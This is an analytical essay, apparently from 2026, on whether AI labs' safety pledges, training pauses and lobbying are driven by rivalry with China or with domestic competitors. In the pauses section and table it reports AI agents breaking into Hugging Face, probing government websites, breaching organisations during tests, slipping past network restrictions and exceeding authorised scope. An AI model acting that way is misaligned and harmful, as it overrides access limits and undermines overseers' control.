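Labs keep their forecasts about rivals private, but they publish the conditions under which they would hold back, and those conditions usually mention competitors. The conditions should concern China or the size of the American lead if a lab is worried about American power, and its competitors, most of which are American, if it is worried about its sales.

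A researcher should copy out the words that trigger or end an obligation and ask which real companies fitted the description at the time. The answer is rarely obvious, because "competitor" covers a company in Hangzhou as well as one in San Francisco. American labs also have a reason not to name each other, since competition law limits what they may agree with each other about slowing down.

### The competitor clauses

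In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. The promise would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter mentions no country, although Altman had warned intelligence officials about a Chinese crash programme a year earlier. Read literally, the promise could have obliged OpenAI to help a Chinese lab, unless OpenAI decided that no lab answerable to the Chinese government was value-aligned.

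The company's later safety rules also do not specify the rival's nationality. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to relax its safeguards if "another frontier AI model developer" releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, then announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

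OpenAI's stated reason for the clause is that one unsafeguarded system raises the danger for everybody, so its own precautions prevent less harm. That reason is not about lost sales or national power. The revision came three months after the release of DeepSeek R1. A Chinese open-weight model would be an obvious trigger, but so would one from Meta. OpenAI has promised to announce any use of the clause, and the announcement would show which developer had prompted it.

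Anthropic's conditions are more informative because they concern delay. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pausing development if it lacked the safeguards that a model's capabilities required. It replaced that commitment in February 2026 and, according to Firstpost, attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

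Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company now promises to delay as needed if it has both a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could compress two years of AI progress into one) and "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead", even without clear evidence that the lead is gone.

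The policy does not say over whom the lead must be, so the closest competitor decides. If $L_D$ is Anthropic's lead over its nearest domestic rival and $L_C$ its lead over the nearest Chinese one, its lead over all competitors is

$$L=\min(L_D,L_C).$$

Suppose Anthropic leads its closest American rival by two months and the closest Chinese lab by seven. Its overall lead would still be two months if every Chinese lab disappeared, but would grow to seven if its American rivals did. On these figures, domestic rivalry determines whether the promise to delay applies, even though the policy names no country.

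Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' precautions, delaying if necessary. The promise applies only when Anthropic has strong evidence that "all competitors" that have such a model, or will soon have one, can show that they have contained the catastrophic risks. A single careless lab among them, American or Chinese, would therefore release Anthropic from its promise. Whether a Chinese lab counts depends on how long a period "soon" covers.

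Foreign states feature more in the policy's recommendations on security. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic wants developers to show that even users "backed by top-tier states" could not cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing a model. Anthropic presumably has China in mind, among others. But this part of the policy treats states as possible thieves or attackers, and the remedy is better protection, which may well slow a lab down.

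By June 2026, Anthropic had made its conditions for a general pause explicitly international. According to Fudan University's summary, Anthropic argued that a lab pausing alone would fall behind its market competitors, technically and commercially, without making the world much safer. A meaningful pause would require well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with verification. The requirement that other countries take part is about China, but the loss Anthropic described from pausing alone was partly commercial.

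### What Amodei asked of his rivals and of China

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei (2026) treated domestic and Chinese rivals differently. He called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He warned of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives", and he also warned that declining to build AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Because he named both races, the essay's general remarks cannot show which one constrains his company, but his requests are more useful evidence.

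The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes a three-step plan. Each frontier lab would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver so that labs could agree on limits, and he described four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

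Amodei did not make a domestic slowdown conditional on Beijing's consent. He asked for tighter chip controls, better protection against model theft, and action against distillation, all of which would preserve the American lead while American labs slowed down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) notes that he acknowledged this lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down. In his plan, then, a lab needs its domestic rivals' cooperation to slow down very much, and the size of the lead over China determines how long they can all continue the slowdown.

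The plan therefore asks the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China. An article in The New Indian Express examines this tension using a two-player race model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model's outcomes depend on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, both players would like to pause, but each fears being the only one to do so. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The article places Amodei's essay in the second situation, because he expects China to continue and wants export controls to hold it back. In the model, a laggard stops sprinting when it starts to see a catastrophe as worse, and taking away its chips does not have that effect.

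### The open letter and the replies

In July, employees of the labs had asked for something less specific in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the signatories, who later numbered more than 1,300. SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* gives the letter's one-sentence request that the US government "support an international effort" to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The letter names no rival and commits nobody to slowing down. The word "international" suggests that the signatories thought an American agreement would not be enough, but it would also suit people who mainly worry that AI will escape human control.

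Some signatories explained their reasons separately. Axios reported that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. His concern was rivalry between states. Most signatories presumably do not decide when their companies release models, but Amodei, whom SmarterX lists as a signatory, does.

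The labs' chief executives mostly welcomed Amodei's essay. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it, and that Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too. He thinks the proposal need not endanger the American lead, because two American companies dominate the frontier and China is too far behind. If the executives agreed with him, they could have endorsed pacing while still caring a great deal about China.

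ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. That delay counts against the argument that a lab can't slow down unless its rivals do too. Zuckerberg may also have had a commercial reason to oppose common limits, since a company behind the leaders needs to improve faster than they do to catch up.

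The firmest geopolitical objection came from Donald Trump, who rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* had reported in July that his administration regarded international AI governance as a handicap against China, though that position might be softening. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. A lab that wanted to avoid slowing down could cite either reaction, so endorsing a slowdown required little of the labs until they acted on it.

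### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some of their work. The table is based on the companies' posts and on reports by Axios, Press Trust of India and Reuters.

| When | What the lab held back | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| **August** | OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July |
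| **August** | Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and some riskier training for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during tests |
| **Late September** | OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent had slipped past network restrictions during training |
| **October** | OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests |
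| **November to January** | Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks | Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay |

The Chinese model Kimi K3 had come close to the frontier in mid-July. A lab that would not slow down while China was gaining should have kept going, but OpenAI paused in August. It paused again in September despite domestic competition, within days of Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 5.5. The pauses are about as surprising under a commercial motive as under a geopolitical one, so they do little to distinguish the two. They do show that a lab could stop by itself for a few weeks despite both races.

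Several other things could explain why OpenAI stopped. The simplest is that its agents were out of control, which would alarm even a company with no rivals. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and a lab that pauses after a break-in may hurry again as soon as it has fixed the fault.

OpenAI also faced legal trouble. The Associated Press reported that its agents had probed US government websites. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the leading labs. Further training could have led to another break-in while investigators were looking for evidence of negligence, so a company concerned only with profit would have had good reason to stop.

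The pauses may also have been too short to hurt OpenAI much. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. A year earlier, when OpenAI had announced no such pause, more than three months passed between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. OpenAI probably lost some sales in October by shelving GPT-6.1, since Anthropic's newer Opus model was already available. But the interval between flagships was no longer than usual, so neither Anthropic nor a Chinese lab had extra time to catch up.

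A pause would be better evidence if it followed no incident, began before any investigation, and lasted long enough to hurt the lab. Anthropic's delay in November comes closest.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei disclosed the delay on 30 November in a second essay, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as a follow-up to the September essay. The delay affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage. Amodei wrote that the time was for improving the security of the model's weights and its alignment, which is how far its behaviour matches what people intend.

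Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He added in brackets that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is almost half the gap between American companies, but only about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. By his figures, the delay put Anthropic's position among American labs at greater risk than the American lead over China.

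Outsiders cannot verify how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see training begin. Anthropic also kept releasing products on schedule. The essay came out eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when a reputation for caution might have appealed to investors. The shares rose about 7% that morning, but index funds had to buy them the same day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors liked the essay. Anthropic probably did not invent the delay, because it had already mentioned it in its October filing for the listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

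Some of what Anthropic gave up may have been staff rather than time. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, notes that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Those researchers might otherwise have kept helping it compete.

Amodei's proposals for other labs are better evidence of which rivals constrain his own. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research into more capable ones, and it wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is therefore willing to wait at least 46 days longer if its American rivals must wait too, even though an American law could not bind labs in China.

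This is close to the counterfactual the test needs, and it points to domestic rivalry. The comparison is imperfect because Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment, and a company may ask for a stricter law than it expects to get. He may also want the law because he distrusts the other labs' safety practices, regardless of how it would affect Anthropic's sales.

China still limits how far Amodei would slow down. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports that Amodei considers an outright pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get to powerful AI first. He thinks the United States can take lesser precautions because it has enough of an advantage and other ways to restrain China. He backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills to restrain it. Thezvi wishes Amodei would say whether he would want an indefinite pause if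 every relevant country joined it. A clear answer would show whether China was his decisive objection or one of several.

### Does a lead over China buy time for safety?

Amodei has argued for years that the United States can be somewhat cautious because it is ahead. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* summarises the plan he described to ChinaTalk in February 2025. Export controls would keep the United States two years ahead of China, and American labs would spend part of that time on safeguards. He feared that if the two countries were level, nothing would stop either from pushing on.

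If Amodei is right, labs should be more careful when China is far behind. So far, the opposite has happened. OpenAI and Google rushed products out in 2023 and early 2024, when Chinese labs were a more distant threat, and the largest number of pauses came in 2026, after Kimi K3. This does not refute Amodei, because the models of 2026 were far more dangerous and had begun to break into other people's computers. Labs might have paused for longer with a bigger lead. But the earlier years show that labs will not necessarily use a comfortable lead to improve safety.

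GPT-4 may be an exception, since OpenAI tested it for six months. By May 2024, after Anthropic had briefly taken the lead, OpenAI was hurrying its tests of GPT-4o. The timing fits the idea that a lead allows patience, but OpenAI had lost its lead to another American company. GPT-4 was also a larger and less predictable advance than GPT-4o. That alone could justify testing it for longer.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos is a better candidate. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI had put a comparable model on general sale in April, while Chinese labs were still months behind. So for the last several weeks of that period, Anthropic held Mythos back although it had already lost its domestic lead in this capability. It may have been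 more able to wait because it was confident about China.

It is still an inference that Anthropic felt able to wait because of its lead. Amodei presented the lead as something Anthropic gave up, and the company had justified the restriction by the danger of cyberattacks. It was also selling other new models throughout the spring. There is no clear case of a lab announcing that it would slow down because China was far enough behind.

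Commercial rivalry may explain why American labs don't use more of their lead over China to slow down. A lab that waits loses first place as soon as its closest rival catches up, and that rival is usually American. An agreement or a law that slowed all the American labs would let them use more of that lead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers starting with domestic regulation for this purpose, although the group's preferred plan begins with international coordination.

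People disagree about how much of the American lead a slowdown would use up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese labs keep up partly by "drafting", a cycling term for riding in the leader's slipstream. They copy methods that American labs have shown to work, and they distil American models. The article estimates that without this help they would be about 13 to 14 months behind, roughly twice the present gap. If American labs held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of material to learn from, so the gap might stay much the same rather than shrink by six months, as intuition suggests. Limits on computing power would use up part of the lead, because Chinese labs could still develop their own methods.

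Even those limits might cost less than they seem to. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one. If capability rises with the logarithm of computing power, as ChinaTalk's reasoning suggests, halving the American share would leave

$$\frac{\ln 4.5}{\ln 9}\approx 0.68,$$

or 68%, of the part of the capability gap that comes from computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* made a similar case in 2025, when it estimated that a tenfold advantage was worth one or two years. It judged the effect of safety measures on the race to be so small that one could not be sure whether they helped or hurt.

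These estimates depend on the United States keeping its advantage in chips. Parrack considers what would happen if export controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power and American companies could not. An executive who expected either might sincerely believe that a slowdown is too risky. But that executive should be much more willing to accept delays that leave the gap with China unchanged, such as holding finished models back for longer tests. If a lab refused even those delays unless its American competitors had to do the same, fear of China would be a poor explanation for its refusal.

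## Lobbying positions before and after the security argument

American technology companies were asking governments for lighter rules before they began warning about China, so those older requests provide a baseline. If a company wanted something for years and later said the country needed it to beat China, fear of China probably did not prompt the request. Fear is a more plausible explanation when a company starts asking for something new that would cost it money.

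### Recording requests and reasons separately

The researcher first finds the earliest statement in which a company used the security argument, then collects the company's testimony, written comments and letters from the years before and after. Each request gets its own entry, which records the date, the audience, the reason the company gave and the likely effect on the company's costs and sales. Someone who has not seen the company's name or stated reason should judge that effect, because people easily find hidden profit in the requests of a company they distrust.

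| Request | Reason | What the combination suggests |
|---|---|---|
| **The company wanted it before** | Security, where it used to give another reason | Mainly a commercial motive |
| **New, and profitable for the company** | The security reason it already used for other requests | A commercial motive, especially if each new request answers a new threat to its business |
| **New, and costly for the company** | Security | A geopolitical motive |
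| **The company drops a request that would have cost it money** | Security | Unclear, because new facts or a friendlier government could explain it |

Suppose a company made 10 requests in the three years before it first used the security framing and 12 in the three years after, with 8 on both lists. The lists contain 14 different requests, so the overlap is 8/14, or 57%. If the company gave a security reason for 1 of the earlier requests and 11 of the later ones, its reasons changed far more than its requests did. Lobbying agendas also change with the bills under consideration, so the researcher also needs the overlap between two earlier periods for comparison. If that was also about 57%, the security framing had no visible effect on how much the company's requests changed.

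A company can have several honest reasons for one request and lead with the one that best suits the listener. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The investor Marc Andreessen has described policymakers who favoured AI regulation until he mentioned China, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. When a company gives a new reason for the same request, its lobbyists may therefore only have learned what works. Comparing what the company told different governments at about the same time helps to reveal this.

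### Choosing the starting date

Three events could mark the start of the security argument. In July 2017 the Chinese government announced a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) notes that some Americans took this as the start of a new period of technological competition. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls this a decisive shift because the controls targeted the computing power behind frontier AI. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1.

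The choice of dividing date can decide the result. Meta was using the China argument by 2018, so a study that divides the record at 2022 or 2025 would find the same argument before and after and conclude that nothing had changed. Dividing it at 2017 leaves almost no earlier record for OpenAI, which started only in December 2015. Dividing it at October 2022 makes the cause of any change hard to identify, because ChatGPT came out the next month and gave OpenAI a large business to protect, which could have changed its lobbying regardless of China.

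January 2025 is perhaps the worst date to use for a before-and-after comparison, though it is the most tempting. DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. A company that changed its lobbying requests afterwards might have been reacting to China or to the new president.

It is better to compare each company's lobbying positions before and after its own first use of the security argument, then repeat the comparison with the general dates. Even then, a company may have used the argument earlier than the public record shows. Altman's 2017 warning to intelligence officials, for example, was private and became public only through later reporting in the New Yorker.

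### Meta and the trade groups

Facebook, now Meta, has the longest record. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square while his company was courting the Chinese government. That year, Facebook was also fighting a lawsuit under an Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before scanning people's faces, and it welcomed a proposal in the state legislature to weaken that law. Facebook therefore had a reason to want looser rules on face recognition before it began talking about Chinese competitors.

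In April 2018 Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He called Chinese internet companies "a real strategic and competitive threat". He accepted that sensitive features such as face recognition should require special consent, but said that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if the law kept them from innovating. A photographer captured his notes. According to the AI Now Institute, they contained an answer in case a senator suggested splitting up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies".

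Other companies and lobby groups took up the argument before ChatGPT was released. In 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper on the national security problems it saw in a set of antitrust bills. Twelve former defence and intelligence officials then signed a letter making a similar argument, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce used the AI race with China to argue against a federal privacy bill.

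Some of these claims were weak even when judged only as security arguments. While American lobbyists warned that antitrust enforcement would help China, Beijing was tightening its own enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent. The Biden administration also rejected the argument in a July 2021 executive order, which said the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition, at home and abroad.

Meta later paid others to make the case. Responsible Statecraft reports that the company spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, an advocacy group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". In 2025 the group campaigned against a patchwork of state AI laws. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that by spring 2026 the group's chief executive was accusing Beijing of trying to talk Americans out of building data centres.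 Experts told Capelouto that China was unlikely to be a significant cause of opposition to the centres, though Chinese state media did exploit it.

Over eight years, the companies kept giving the same reason while their requests moved from privacy and antitrust to state AI laws and data centres. Each request came when a new law or protest threatened the industry's plans, as one would expect if the companies chose their requests for commercial reasons. American Edge is weaker evidence of what Meta's leaders believe, because a group that exists to promote American technology against foreign rivals will mention China whatever its funders think.

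### OpenAI's changing requests

OpenAI's record is more mixed. The table draws on its public filings, Altman's testimony and press reports.

| When and to whom | What OpenAI wanted | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| **2017, US intelligence officials** | Billions in government funding | A supposed Chinese crash programme |
| **2019, US Patent and Trademark Office** | Confirmation that training on copyrighted works is fair use | Copyright doctrine and the cost of legal uncertainty |
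| **September 2022, EU officials** | No automatic high-risk label for general-purpose models | The risk depends on how people use a model |
| **May 2023, US Senate** | A federal agency to license the most capable models | Safety, with a remark that US leadership was critical |
| **August 2024, California** | Federal instead of state rules for frontier models | Innovation, competitiveness and national security |
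| **March 2025, White House** | Relief from state laws, fair use, infrastructure and faster government purchasing | China |
| **May 2025, US Senate** | Light rules, and no government approval before a release | The American lead |

The copyright request fits the commercial pattern best. In 2019 OpenAI argued that training an AI system on copyrighted works was already lawful under the fair-use doctrine, which allows some copying without permission. It made the same request to the White House in March 2025, arguing that if Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones did not, "the race for AI is effectively over" (OpenAI, 2025). A few weeks later, according to Politico, OpenAI asked Britain for a broad copyright exception too. It argued that the right choices could make Britain the AI capital of Europe.

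Within weeks, OpenAI gave two governments different reasons for much the same request. Both reasons could be sincere, but neither can fully explain a request that OpenAI was already making in 2019.

The rest of the March 2025 submission responded to the Trump administration's call for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in it. Looking at how each main proposal would likely affect OpenAI is more informative than counting mentions.

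| Proposal | China reason | Likely effect on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Relief from state AI laws for companies that work voluntarily with the federal government** | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones | Lower compliance costs and less liability |
| **Keep AI exports from China but open them to more countries** | Other countries might build on Chinese AI instead | More foreign customers, and little lost revenue because OpenAI did not offer its products in China |
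| **Protect training on copyrighted works** | Chinese developers will use the data anyway | Lower licensing costs and legal risk |
| **Public support for power and data centres** | Global investment would otherwise go to projects that China backs | Cheaper capital and electricity |
| **Faster government adoption** | China has ambitious adoption targets | More government sales |

All five would help OpenAI financially. On exports, the company openly asked the government to apply a "commercial growth lens". It proposed treating the world outside China and its allies as the total market, and countries that prefer "democratic" AI as the part American companies could serve. It also wanted faster security approval of AI products for government use, which took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three for commercial equivalents. It suggested as one criterion that a supplier be an American company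 with its own model in the top 20 of a recognised test, which OpenAI would easily meet.

A few of OpenAI's smaller proposals would have cost the company something. It suggested requiring AI companies to give public universities meaningful amounts of computing power, and it listed possible security rules for data centres in allied countries. The university proposal most clearly imposed a cost on AI companies, but OpenAI justified it mainly by the need for trained workers, not by competition with China.

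In a narrower request about energy in October 2025, OpenAI told the same White House office that keeping the American lead depended on chips, data, talent and energy (OpenAI, 2025). It wanted the country to add 100 gigawatts of generating capacity a year and extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. The security argument was relevant because China was adding capacity much faster than the United States. But OpenAI was also planning enormous data centres and needed others to supply the electricity and help pay for it.

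### Altman's reversal on licensing

Altman's testimony is the main exception to the pattern of stable requests. On 16 May 2023 he asked senators to create an agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could withdraw their licences. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for the American lead. He still wanted some rules, but of a kind that "does not slow us down" (quoted in Abiri).

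Altman may have sincerely decided that China was now too close behind for licensing. But the licensing proposal may always have burdened OpenAI less than it seemed to. Critics said at the time that licences would protect the company from newcomers. Altman told the senators that new laws should not stop smaller companies, researchers and open-source developers, which is some evidence against that suspicion.

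OpenAI's conduct in Europe suggests another explanation. TIME reported that the company told EU officials in September 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Eight days after his 2023 Senate testimony, Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the coming AI Act, though he withdrew the threat within days. The EU was close to passing a bill and the US was not. OpenAI was resisting strict rules in Brussels while inviting them in Washington, a difference with no obvious connection to China.

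The change of government is another confounder. In 2023 Altman testified to a Democratic-controlled Senate subcommittee whose chair wanted to regulate AI. In 2025 he testified to a committee led by Ted Cruz, who had called the hearing to discuss winning the AI race. Altman had already called American leadership critical in 2023, and he was more consistent about that than about the policy he thought it required.

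OpenAI changed its position again in 2026. It had wanted a voluntary arrangement in March 2025, but Reuters reported on 9 September 2026 that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. Chinese models had become closer competitors by then, so if fear of China had been OpenAI's main reason for opposing binding rules, it should have opposed them more firmly. But after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI also had reason to show legislators that it took safety seriously.

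OpenAI's new position kept part of its old one. The company had wanted national rules instead of state ones since at least August 2024, and a single national law could still spare it from complying with many state laws. To judge how much its request had changed, one would have to compare what it would cost OpenAI to comply with the rules it wanted and with the state laws they might replace.

### Google and Anthropic

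Just Security found that the March 2025 submissions from companies, universities and advocacy groups shared several themes, including energy infrastructure, federal limits on state AI laws, and export controls. Google's submission fits the pattern of a company keeping its request but changing its reason. In June 2023 Google told the Commerce Department that existing regulators should oversee AI in their own fields, with technical help from a central agency, and opposed a new "Department of AI". In 2025 it asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, citing national security and a "global AI competition".

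Google also said that copyright and privacy laws could "impede appropriate access to data", according to Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan* (2025). Google trains models on huge amounts of text and earns most of its money from advertising, so it has good reasons to want looser rules on both, whatever happens in China.

Google did change one policy in February 2025, when it dropped a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI. The change could have been a response to China, but it also opened more military contracts to Google, whose rivals were already moving into that market. Because it was profitable, the change is weak evidence of a geopolitical motive.

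Anthropic is harder to test this way because it was founded only in 2021 and has almost no record from before the security argument. In Senate testimony in July 2023, Amodei warned that AI posed "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years. He said a pause in American development would hand AI's power to adversaries, but also that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release.

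By March 2025 Anthropic had softened that request. It asked the government to develop the ability to quickly test powerful models, but did not ask for a law requiring models to pass before release. It also urged agencies to remove barriers to AI deployment and warned that developers might move overseas if they could not get enough electricity. Like OpenAI, it had adapted to a government that disliked regulation.

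Anthropic differed from OpenAI and Google over state laws. In June 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In September, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, while OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic and OpenAI both said that America had to stay ahead of China, so this belief alone cannot explain why OpenAI wanted relief from state laws and Anthropic did not.

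The endorsement also doesn't prove that Anthropic was putting security above profit. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so complying with SB 53 probably cost it little, and customers who valued caution may have approved of the endorsement. In this case, the two companies' commercial positions predict their requests better than their shared argument about China does.

### Chip exports

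Companies also draw opposite conclusions about chips from the China argument. Anthropic says American power depends on keeping advanced chips out of China. Nvidia says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for export controls to encourage China to build its own.

Nvidia had a large financial stake in selling to China. Its revenue from China, including Hong Kong, was about $17 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, or 13% of its total. When the US government began requiring a licence to export its H20 chip to China that April, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for inventory it could no longer sell.

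Anthropic loses no sales to the controls, and any scarce chip that Nvidia does not sell to China can go to another buyer. Large cloud companies have interests on both sides, since they have an interest in selling computing abroad and in securing more chips for themselves. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among others, has resisted stronger controls. But the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft supported a bill to give American customers priority over Chinese buyers of advanced chips.

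Two facts count in favour of Anthropic's sincerity. First, its position has been fairly stable. Amodei asked the Senate to secure the chip supply chain in 2023, and Anthropic kept asking for tight controls after Trump took office, although Sacks openly attacked the company. Second, Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and two months later at Davos Amodei still compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. A company concerned only with profit would have hesitated to insult an investor whose chips it needed, even if tighter controls also helped its business.

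### Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic's decision in September 2025 to stop serving companies under Chinese majority ownership is better evidence of motive than any lobbying submission, because the company gave up existing sales. An executive told the Financial Times that the decision would cost Anthropic revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". A loss of $200 million to $300 million a year would be about 4 to 6% of its annualised revenue, which had just passed $5 billion. The loss estimate comes from the company, and outsiders cannot tell how many of those customers would have stayed.

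The ban also gave Anthropic some protection against distillation. But other American labs faced the same danger, and by Anthropic's account none of them had a comparable rule. Either that protection alone was not worth the lost sales, or Anthropic had more to gain from a ban than they did. Anthropic sold mainly to businesses and was trying to win government work, so a reputation for security may have been unusually valuable to it.

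The ban is moderate evidence that fear of China affected whom Anthropic served. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had kept the ban after its commercial benefits disappeared, for example because Chinese labs had no further use for Anthropic's outputs. The ban is not evidence about the timing of Anthropic's releases.

### Studies of hearings and public comments

Studies that cover many speakers are useful because individual companies are easy to cherry-pick. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. She grouped passages by theme and used the term "AI nationalism" for the appeal to American values that senators took up from industry witnesses. For instance, the head of Deep Media warned against "the Chinese model approach" to regulation, and Nvidia's chief scientist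 spoke of preserving the American lead.

The study shows how the argument spread within a hearing, but it cannot show whether companies changed their positions, because all six hearings took place after ChatGPT's release and Leach did not count how often witnesses mentioned China. Her theme also covers appeals to small business and free markets, not only China. The paper gives the number of people who testified as 21 but elsewhere describes industry representatives as ten of sixteen participants, so the industry's share of the witnesses is uncertain.

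Her material also shows why requests and reasons need to be recorded separately. At the first of these hearings, Altman asked for licensing, while Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Both talked about protecting innovation, but an agency that adopted IBM's approach would have regulated OpenAI very differently from one that adopted Altman's.

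In a larger study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They kept 2,664 after removing very short comments, mass-campaign letters and other unsuitable files. They used an AI model to extract the evidence each commenter cited and sorted the commenters into six groups, including businesses, universities and civil society organisations. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than the others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources.

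That result bears only indirectly on motive, because a business may believe claims it doesn't support with research, or may cite research chosen to suit its interests. The researchers did not record mentions of China, but their method could be adapted to extract commenters' requests and reasons. Their model identified citations and authors' names fairly reliably, scoring 0.81 to 0.89 out of 1, but scored only 0.70 for authors' affiliations. Affiliation errors would matter here because putting a lab's comment in the wrong group would blur the difference between companies and everyone else.

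Researchers could study the more than 10,000 comments on the AI Action Plan that the White House (2025) published. But the request for comments quoted Trump's aim of American dominance, which gave commenters a reason to mention foreign rivals. A fair study would compare these comments with responses to earlier requests that asked similar questions, or at least control for the request's wording.

Lobbying disclosures are less useful. The quarterly reports that lobbyists file under federal law list bills, topics and the agencies they contacted, but usually not their arguments or even which side they took. Counting the word "China" in these reports would mostly pick up lobbying on bills about China, such as those on export controls, and wouldn't show why companies lobbied.

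### If DeepSeek R1 changed the facts

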